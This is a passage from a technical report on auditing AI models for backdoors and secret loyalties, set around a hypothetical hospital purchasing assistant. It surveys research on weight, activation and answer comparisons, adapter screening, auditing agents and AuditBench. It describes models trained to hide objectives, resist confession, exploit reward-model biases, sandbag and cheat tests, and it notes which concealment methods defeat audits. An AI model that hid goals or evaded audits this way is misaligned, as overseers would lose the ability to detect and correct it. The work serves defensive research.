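| The medical firm omits the laboratory's model from its card | No | Comparing weights with many possible parents |
| An insider at the medical firm alters a checkpoint before signing | No | Replaying the training, or auditing the model |
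| The contractor trains on extra examples and doesn't list them | No | The same |
| The contractor lists all its data, but some are poisoned | No | Examining the data, or auditing the model |

The signatures protect each file as it moves between companies, but they don't link one file to the next. The contractor's signature covers the assistant, but the claim that the assistant came from the medical firm's model depends on the contractor's honesty.

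An omission can do harm even if everyone is honest. If the medical firm forgets to name its model's parent and researchers later find a backdoor in the laboratory's model, a search for that model's descendants won't reach the hospital. The contractor's records would contain no warning, even though they were accurate.

If the contractor runs the assistant on its own servers, the hospital never receives the files and can't check a hash, so it has no direct way to tell whether the model answering today is the one it approved.

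### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own coding model without mentioning that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer discovered this within hours by finding the model's identifier in a request that Cursor's software sent. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery instead.

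Both companies then confirmed it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised to name it next time. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), dated the same month, identifies the parent as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, and says the company chose it based partly on internal tests of coding knowledge.

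The Composer 2 case shows how little customers could have learned about a well-known product from public records. They couldn't compare the weights, because Cursor hadn't published them. They learned the parent model's name so quickly because someone had left it in a network request. None of this suggests that Composer 2 contains a hidden behaviour or that Cursor broke Kimi's licence.

The later disclosure was also partial. The technical report describes the further pretraining data only as a large mix of mostly code. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, and lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Customers who worry about Kimi now know to test it, but they have learned little about what Cursor added.

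The case attracted attention in Congress. In April 2026, two committees wrote to Cursor's owner, Anysphere, and to Airbnb about their use of Chinese models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, released in November, found that American companies already use such models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Its foreword warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, each carrying the original's "training and behavior".

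That last claim is too broad, because further training can greatly weaken a hidden behaviour, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. The committees' point about tracking is better supported, since even a customer who asks every supplier for its country of origin could have missed Composer 2.

### Legal duties on those who modify models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too if, as a rule of thumb, the modification uses more than a third of the computing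 used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026.

A small hostile fine-tune falls far below that threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations

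A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Lamerton and Roger trained in their loyalty to a politician with about 60,000 conversations. If each had 500 tokens, one pass through them on this model would take

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ calculations

The threshold is about 167,000 times the computing that the hostile fine-tune needs. If modifiers can't find out how much computing the original model took, the guidelines give a fallback threshold. For a model that isn't classed as a systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ calculations, still about 23,000 times what the hostile fine-tune needs.

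Composer 2 is at the other extreme. The Decoder reports a Cursor employee's estimate that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and the rest from Cursor. If the estimate refers to computing power, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. The rule would therefore require documentation from a company that openly sells a heavily retrained model, but not from a contractor who takes an afternoon to add a preference for one supplier.

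The Commission had sensible reasons for this threshold. It wanted to spare thousands of small developers from paperwork, and computing is easy to measure. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the way a model behaves. A lower threshold wouldn't help much, because a contractor who cheats a hospital would presumably also leave the cheating out of the documentation. A contract that requires the contractor to hand over the training data and the parent model's hash protects the hospital better. A false statement in those records would also be easier to prove than an intention to favour a supplier.

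American policy has concentrated on the country a model comes from. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors, but no general ban. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials have discussed making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage reliance on them without new restrictions. This was still a proposal in late November. Companies may react before any rule exists. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

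Any rule about a model's origin needs to define descent. Composer 2 has an American publisher and Chinese ancestors, so a ban on models with Chinese ancestors would cover it but a ban on models from Chinese publishers would not. Cisco argues that these rules should match their purpose. If the government is worried about who receives the data, it should ask who hosts the model and who can update it. If it is worried about inherited flaws, it needs to know the model's parents, and the publisher's nationality is a poor substitute for that.

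### Proving what happened in training

All these records depend on the maker's honesty. Several groups have looked for ways to let someone else check the training itself.

*vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, describes proof-of-learning, an approach from 2021. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and logs the exact data and settings used between saves. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved weights. The trainer needs little beyond storage to keep the log, but the checker needs hardware that can train the full model. The results rarely match exactly, because small differences in how processors round and add numbers build up, so the checker has to accept anything within a set tolerance. Later work, some of it by the method's inventors, found attacks that exploit this tolerance.

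*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) strengthened proof-of-learning in two ways. The trainer must commit to the random seed in advance, so they can't try many data orders and keep a convenient one. The checker also uses the fact that a model briefly predicts an example unusually well just after training on it. If a logged batch leaves no such improvement, the trainer probably didn't use it. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, in experiments on language models that are small by current standards, such as a 124-million-weight GPT-2.

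Showing that the trainer used nothing else is much harder. Suppose a log has 1,000 intervals and the trainer slipped unlisted examples into five of them. A checker who replays 50 intervals at random has a 23% chance of picking at least one of the five, and would need to replay about 450 for a 95% chance. Replaying that much of a large pretraining run would be too expensive. But fine-tuning is often cheap enough to replay completely, so the hospital could reasonably ask an outside laboratory to repeat all of the contractor's work.

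The vTune method takes less computation. It lets customers who supply their own data check whether the provider skipped the training, for instance by returning the original model unchanged. Before handing over the data, the customer adds a few examples that pair unusual phrases with unusual replies. If the finished model responds to those phrases with the planted replies, the provider must have trained on at least some of the added examples.

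In the experiments, planted examples made up 0.5% of the data, and a model passed if at least a tenth of the phrases drew the right reply. With 7,200 training examples there would be 36 planted ones, and four correct replies would be enough. If a provider who hadn't trained the model had a one in ten billion chance of guessing each reply, the probability of four or more correct guesses would be about

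(36 choose 4) × (10⁻¹⁰)⁴ = 58,905 × 10⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁶

The researchers tested Gemma and Llama 2 models with 2 to 13 billion weights, as well as closed models from OpenAI, and report p-values of around 10⁻⁴⁰. The provider had to do only about 1% more work. A failed test doesn't prove that the provider skipped the training, since the model may not have learned the replies.

The hospital's contractor could train on all of the hospital's orders, add secret examples, and still pass the check easily. The method also leaves a small backdoor in the finished model, although the customer planted it and knows what it does.

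Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest guarantee that a calculation was done as described. With a zero-knowledge proof, a trainer can convince a checker that particular data and a particular procedure produced a model, without revealing the data or the weights. But Zhang and colleagues put this at roughly 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. They cite a specialised 2024 system that took 15 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 examples, for an image model with about 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 8 billion would need more than eight days per step, and a fine-tune of 1,000 steps would take about 23 years. Newer systems may be much faster, but proofs would need an enormous speedup to be practical for the hospital's assistant.

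Secure hardware is a more practical compromise. Some processors, including NVIDIA's data-centre chips since the H100, can run a program in a protected area and sign a report of which software was running. If that software also records the hashes of the parent, the data and the finished model, the signed report links all three. The chip does the ordinary calculations, so this method is far faster than a cryptographic proof and can work for large models. But the checker has to trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected areas. A contractor who owns the server would have physical access to it, so the hospital should prefer a machine run by somebody else.

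Cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and replays of the full training log would each make it harder for a contractor to edit weights directly or train on undeclared data. This would help investigators, who would know which data to examine. But each method starts from the parent model's weights, and none shows that the parent was free of hidden purposes.

A proof of training also doesn't show that the declared data were clean. If the contractor lists 60,000 past orders as its training data but has altered some of them to favour one supplier, a perfect proof will confirm only that the model was trained on those orders. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital wouldn't see the orders. If it insisted on reading them, it might notice that one supplier wins suspiciously often. The preference would be harder to notice if the examples came from a teacher model that shared it, since such examples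 can look ordinary.

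## Checking a derived model against its parent

Once the hospital knows which model its purchasing assistant came from, it can examine what the contractor changed rather than the whole assistant. If the parent's weights are P and the assistant's are C, the contractor's changes are C − P. Most of the assistant's abilities came from the parent, so the subtraction removes them. Auditors call a trusted copy of the parent a reference model.

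An auditor who has a reference model can compare its weights, internal activity or answers with the assistant's. Comparing weights requires both files, and works only if the assistant started from the parent's weights. If a distilled student started from new random weights, the auditor could compare its answers with the teacher's instead. If the contractor hands over its training data, the auditor can also search the data for the cause of a change.

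### Why finding a difference is the easy part

It takes little text to tell two closely related models apart. In everyday chat, Lamerton and Roger's loyal models differed from the originals by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0019 to 0.0052 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms).

Suppose the auditor lets the parent write some text and looks up two probabilities for each token, P from the parent and Q from the derived model. The sum of ln(P/Q) over all the tokens is the logarithm of how many times more probable the text is under the parent. Each token adds 0.0043 on average, so the number of tokens needed to reach 20 to 1 is

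ln 20 / 0.0043 = 2.996 / 0.0043 ≈ 700

If the models were identical, the ratio would stay at 1 however long the text was. When they differ, the result varies from text to text. After 700 tokens (about 500 words), the sum averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so roughly one text in nine would favor the wrong model. With 7,000 tokens, that would almost never happen.

Models with planted backdoors can be about this close to the originals. In *Lazare, veni foras*, the research behind Microsoft's warning about edited neurons, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured differences of 0.0022 to 0.018 nats per token on harmless text. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 170 to 1,400 tokens.

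The calculation requires both models' probabilities, and it can't be used to determine the purpose of the difference. The contractor's honest training on past orders would also produce a difference, quite possibly a larger one. An average of 0.0043 could come from a slightly more formal style throughout, or from the derived model making one token in a thousand about 74 times less probable.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes giving leading AI models the weights of a parent and two adapters as plain text and asking which adapter was malicious. The AI models could often tell which adapter was suspicious, but not what it did.

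### Comparing weights

For any one matrix in the model, let ΔW be the derived model's version minus the parent's. When the model's internal activity at that point is a, the derived model's matrix produces an extra output of ΔW·a. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the change into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part adds some of the direction u to the matrix's output when the pattern v appears in the input, and σ sets how strongly. An auditor can sort the parts by σ and study the largest. For a rank-16 adapter, the matrix has at most 16 parts.

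Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the strongest output directions to monitor a model in use. Their program records how closely the model's internal activity normally lines up with each direction, and flags any request that produces activity outside that range. In nine tests on backdoored models, it caught 93% to 100% of requests containing a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a wider range for the method, 56% to 100%.

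The nth ordinary request has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, t is 1,280, and the hospital would need 256,000 ordinary requests to guarantee a rate no higher than 1%. This is a worst case, because many directions will set new records on the same requests.

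A monitor of this kind can catch a backdoor only when someone triggers it. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to examine three popular chat models in advance, and found signs of training they believe was undocumented, including training on Chinese ideological content and on prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried to detect and explain a backdoor without running text through either model. A script compares the weight change with the list of numbers that represents each token, then writes a one-page summary of the tokens the change affects most. A language model reads this summary and a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then judges whether the change does anything else that matters for security.

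Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to write code that sent web requests to the wrong address when a trigger appeared. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean versions, or 2.2%. When Bulut removed the lines of the summary that showed the redirection, the reviewing model flagged none of the 47. When the brief said the redirection was intended, it flagged one.

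The brief would be just as important in the hospital's case. A summary of its assistant's weights might include many suppliers' names, because the contractor trained the assistant on orders that contained them. The auditor would have to notice that one name stood out and know that the hospital hadn't asked for it to.

Bulut designed the summary around one kind of backdoor, and the method did worse on others. It found 11 of 16 backdoors that substituted a look-alike address and none of the 12 that changed a single character. Bulut also could not show that the language model did better than a short script given the same page. The language model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on cases that should raise an alarm and cases that shouldn't) was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

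### Microsoft's guidance on edited neurons

Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's November 2026 guidance recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared parent before deployment and after each update. An auditor can also look at how evenly the changes are spread, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas planted neurons usually involve large changes to a few weights.

Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 8 billion weights by editing seven neurons in a layer of more than 12,000. These edits would barely affect an average over the layer, but sorting the neurons by how much they changed should put those seven near the top. If the hospital runs a compressed copy, its auditor should compress the reference model the same way before comparing the two.

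This advice is aimed at direct edits. Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model also changes weights broadly, so finding no small set of large changes is no evidence against a trained-in loyalty. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its parent, and report that this helps an auditor find trained behaviours too.

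Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft therefore also advises customers to limit what an agent can do, for example by running its code in isolation and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

### Comparing internal activity

Researchers have compared models' internal activity for several years. In 2024, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a method for tracking how internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) change when a model becomes a sleeper agent. A simpler method proved very informative.

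In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran fine-tuned models and their parents on the openings of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged each model's activity halfway through the network across the texts, then subtracted the parent's average from the fine-tuned model's.

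They then converted this difference into a list of related tokens. They also added a magnified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model wrote, which exaggerated the effects of the training. One model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from data that contained only numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the exaggerated version of this model offered "a cozy cat coffee".

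The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and the exaggerated answers and could send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. A similar agent without the activity differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. For more detailed descriptions, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

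Minder and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that these models had unusually narrow training. If every example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its error by favouring cakes all the time, even on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the telltale direction with the parent's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

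Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even when there was only a tenth as much ordinary text as specialised data. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject, although two of the three models still learned most of the false facts they were taught. In a separate test, broad chat training left little or no trace.

The 91% figure is therefore too optimistic for a product trained on varied data. The hospital's assistant probably had fairly narrow training, since the contractor used past orders. But the clearest trace would be of purchasing in general, and the trace of a preference that affects only large orders from one supplier could be much fainter.

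### Comparing answers

An auditor can compare the two models' answers without looking inside either model. The auditor gives both the same ordinary texts and records which next tokens are more likely under the derived model than under its parent. Tokens that keep appearing on this list may indicate what the training was about. The method works better with the models' scores for every token, but an auditor who has only written answers can still compare those.

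Bulut tried a small version of this comparison on the same backdoored models, using six example tasks that did not contain the trigger. The reviewing model flagged 46 of 47 backdoored versions when it compared answers and 40 when it read the summary of the weights. For backdoored adapters, it flagged 41 of 48 from the answers and none from the weights.

These results depended on the backdoor slightly affecting ordinary answers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) examined what happens when it doesn't. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, using two training methods for one of them. They also trained a version of each of these six models to behave like the parent on ordinary prompts. They then compared weights, activity and answers on the resulting 12 test cases.

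Each method's score depended on how high it ranked a word that described the hidden behaviour. The best weight comparison put such a word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Comparing answers worked as well as any other method on the original backdoors, but comparing answers and comparing activity both did far worse on the versions trained to look normal. Other modifications hid a backdoor from the weight comparisons but not from comparisons of answers or activity. An auditor should therefore use more than one kind of comparison.

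The scores make detection look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to pick a suspicious word out of lists of mostly harmless ones.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also showed up in the controls. One method ranked the trigger as highly in the control as in the backdoored model, because both models had learned to recognize it.

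Auditors can't separate the effects of a backdoor from those of ordinary fine-tuning by comparing a model only with its parent. They also need clean fine-tunes of the same parent. Bulut made up to 30 of these so that the summary could show which changes were routine. The hospital could do something similar by training the parent on the hospital's past orders, as long as it had checked those orders itself.

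### Screening adapters

Adapters are small and easy to share, so a quick way to screen them would be valuable. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so buyers have reason to want independent tests on adapters the company didn't make or choose.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines only an adapter's weights. For each of three parent models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers used 400 harmless adapters to establish what is normal. The detector cleanly separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones for all three models.

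This result is compatible with Bulut's 0 out of 48 because the tasks were different. The detector looks for an unusual statistical pattern in the numbers, whereas Bulut's reviewer needed recognisable words in the summary. A flag means the adapter differs from the 400 harmless ones, and someone still has to find out why.

Harmless adapters can also be unusual. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) covers 273 models, some of which had lost their tendency to refuse requests. A signal based on weight differences wrongly flagged harmless adapter-style edits. Combining it with a measure of internal activity worked better, giving a randomly chosen model that had lost this tendency a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

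Even a good detector would produce many false alarms on a large platform. If it flags only adapters that look stranger than all 400 harmless examples, it will still flag about one harmless adapter in 400 by chance, or about 250 in 100,000.

### An auditing agent with the training data

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can form a theory about what the training did before questioning the model. In the politician study, screening the data also worked better than questioning the finished model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the data, the parent and the derived model, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10.

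They wanted to help companies that let customers fine-tune models through an API. Their test set contained eight hostile fine-tunes, designed to get past a model's safeguards, and five harmless ones. A standard content filter would have missed the hostile data, since each training example looked harmless on its own. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often the agent correctly identified hostile fine-tunes at three false-positive rates.

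| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and a safety test the agent could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

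Questioning the model was almost useless without the training data, because the agent didn't know what would set off the harmful behaviour. With the data, it could work out a secret code or find a trigger, then use it to question the model. At the 1% rate, the agent detected every type of attack at least some of the time.

The agent had most trouble with subliminal learning, where the data consisted of innocent-looking numbers, and it also struggled with harmful requests hidden in ordinary-looking verse. When only 1% of the data was hostile, the agent usually missed it until the researchers added a tool that summarised the whole dataset.

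The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile. It comes with a 1% false-positive rate, which is a single false alarm because there were only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes. Avoiding that false alarm would require raising the threshold from 9 to 10, which would reduce detection to 6.2%. Combining several audits may make the results more stable. When a second agent reviewed ten separate audits that used only data and questions, detection with no false positives rose from 5.6% to 49.4%.

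Some alarms about fine-tunes made without bad intentions had a real basis. A model trained on Kashmiri, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests because the training had weakened its safeguards.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which ten are hostile. At these rates, the agent would catch five or six of the hostile ones and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. The hospital has only one assistant to check, so it can investigate an alarm thoroughly. But the agent looked for dangerous answers, and a recommendation for the wrong surgical gloves isn't dangerous in that sense. The hospital would have to brief the agent, as Bulut did, and ask it to look for favouritism.

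### When the parent is missing, misnamed or compromised

If the parent is no longer available, an earlier ancestor may be good enough. Minder and colleagues compared some of their models with the basic pretrained version instead of the chat version they had fine-tuned. The difference then included all the chat training, but the agent still identified the narrow fine-tuning about as well as it had when using the chat version.

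Methods that use no reference are less dependable. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their technique to a model's weights without subtracting the parent's, it worked perfectly on some models and barely better than chance on others. Zeng and colleagues report that detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints without a reference, but also 9.7% of unedited ones. If one checkpoint in 100 contained such an edit, about one flag in twelve would be correct.

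A contractor might also name the wrong parent. The tests of common descent would quickly expose an unrelated model, but a close relative is more confusing. Suppose the true parent is P, the assistant is P + c and the named model is a sibling, P + d. The auditor would then calculate

(P + c) − (P + d) = c − d

If the hospital compares the assistant with a sibling model instead of the parent, the result mixes the contractor's changes with the reverse of the sibling maker's changes. If the sibling's maker had trained it to avoid one supplier, the assistant could appear to favour that supplier even though the contractor had done nothing wrong. The hospital should also get its reference copy from the parent's developer and check the signature, because a contractor could supply an altered copy that already contains the hidden preference.

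The comparison fails if the genuine parent was already compromised. Let P₀ be a clean version of the parent and b the change that planted a backdoor in it. The hospital's copy of the parent is P₀ + b, and the assistant is P₀ + b + c. Subtracting the parent from the assistant cancels out the backdoor and leaves only c, the change made in deriving the assistant. Comparing the models' activity or answers also misses the backdoor if the inherited behaviour survived fine-tuning unchanged. Egler and colleagues state that they assume the parent is harmless.

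A clean result can therefore help show that the contractor didn't add a hidden purpose, but the assistant may still have inherited one from its parent. The hospital could compare the parent with its own parent, and repeat this for as long as it can get trusted copies. Eventually it would reach a model trained from random weights, which has no parent to compare it with.

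## Auditing a model that has no trusted parent

The hospital may have no trusted parent to compare its purchasing assistant with. The contractor could refuse to name the parent, or the hospital could suspect that the parent was already compromised. An auditor then has to find undisclosed behaviour by studying a single model. Ordinary questioning does this poorly. In Lamerton and Roger's study, auditors who ran static tests on the loyal Qwen models found nothing unless they already knew which politician the models favoured. More elaborate methods do better, but each works only on some kinds of hidden behaviour, and several require access to the model's weights.

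### The auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an auditing game, an exercise in which people try to discover a behaviour that researchers have secretly trained into a model. Four teams investigated the same model.

Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. If the reward model has a bias, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation, the chatbot can score well without answering well. The researchers trained their model on documents describing 52 such biases, then trained it to exploit them and to hide that it was doing so.

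This model had a hidden behaviour but no principal, because nobody gains from unwanted film recommendations. The game is still relevant to secret loyalties, because an auditor looking for a broad loyalty would have to trace many small oddities back to one general aim, as these auditors did.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which three of the four teams found the objective, and another in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

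Marks and colleagues also tried two ways of getting the model to reveal information about the biases without answering as an assistant. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In third-person sampling, it continues a text about an assistant that is behaving strangely. The first method worked in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 user persona samples, or 25 third-person samples, for a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing sample, and would then have to recognise it.

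*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) released a similar model, based on Llama 3.3, so that anyone could practise on it. The model learned to exploit even the five biases the researchers had kept out of its main training examples, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. After the final round of concealment training, both sampling techniques almost always failed.

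The researchers ran each technique 100 times. At the original rate, third-person sampling should have produced about eleven revealing answers, so the new model was harder to expose that way. The result for user persona sampling is less clear, because a technique that works 1.2% of the time will fail 100 times in a row about 30% of the time.

The replication team then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature was active when the model recommended films, quoted countries' populations, used needless decimal places or urged people to vote. It was also active on the training documents about biased reward models. An auditor who noticed this might have guessed that the habits had a common cause. But the researchers already knew the cause, and the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text.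 They say they don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

### AuditBench

Human teams are hard to assemble, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic described three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* and reported that they had uncovered hidden goals in test models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent on five models. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

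AuditBench, published in February 2026, tests agents on models that hide a trained behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into separate copies of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation, as with one model that subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and another that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

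The researchers trained four models for each of the 14 behaviours, 56 in total. They installed the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalised confessions.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model it is auditing and, in most of the 13 configurations, use one other tool. At the end it submits ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if another AI model judges that any of them matches the real behaviour. The table gives some of the results.

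| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, and text completion means giving it plain text to continue, as in Lamerton and Roger's tests. These two techniques and user persona sampling did not help when the agent had to invent the inputs itself, but they became the three best tools when a helper model generated many varied inputs, ran them and gave the agent the results.

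The agent had ten guesses but no list of possible behaviours, so the hard part was thinking of the right hypothesis. If it had known the 14 candidates, picking ten at random would have succeeded 71% of the time, a higher rate than with any tool in the study. Each single-tool figure in the table rests on 896 audits, but these cover only 14 behaviours, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

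The agent rarely discovered through chat alone that one target model favoured Anthropic's researchers, because the agent had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. When the helper model made the target write users' messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the target treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the milder concealment training.

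An auditor could try the same thing on the hospital's assistant by having it write purchasing requests. If it kept inventing large orders from one supplier's catalogue, the auditor would know what to test next. The pattern wouldn't prove a hidden purpose, because the contractor's ordinary training on past orders could also produce it.

### Why the way a model was trained matters

The 58.0% average combines very different results for the two ways of installing a behaviour. On models trained with documents, text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stricter kind. The average on models trained with conversations must therefore have been only about 31%. This difference makes sense because a model that has learned from documents about itself tends to produce similar documents when given plain text to continue.

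The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on conversations and had also received the stricter concealment training. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of audits of these models, averaged over all the tools. Nine of the 12 tools made its results worse than chat alone, and none improved them by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models are the closest match to the hospital's situation, because a contractor would most naturally train a purchasing assistant on examples of orders and answers.

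How much white-box tools helped also depended on how the model was trained. On models trained with documents and given the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained with conversations. After the stricter concealment training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

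This is a disappointing result for methods that use the weights, but it doesn't contradict the much better results from comparing a model with its parent. Minder and colleagues' agent worked from the difference between two models' activity. The AuditBench tools examined a single model's activity, so the agent using them had to find the hidden behaviour among everything else the model was doing.

### When an agent has the evidence and misses it

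Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent then failed to use. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Some tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and often used them to test theories that the summaries suggested. Steering a model towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

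Clear evidence did not always help the agent find the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. On a different model, which was sceptical about AI laws, the same tool showed a feature related to AI regulation. This feature pointed almost directly to the behaviour, and the agent's success rate rose from 1 audit in 16 to 8 in 16.

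Developers therefore can't show that a tool works just by finding the hidden behaviour in its output, because they know the answer and will recognise evidence that an auditor would overlook. The gap may narrow as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models even in 2025, and a stronger agent might need less help choosing what to ask.

*Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) describes a way to train models to report behaviours they have learned. Using AuditBench's standard agent, it reports substantially better results than any earlier white-box or black-box tool, so 58.0% is no longer the best result. Adding an adapter requires access to the weights, or the cooperation of whoever holds them.

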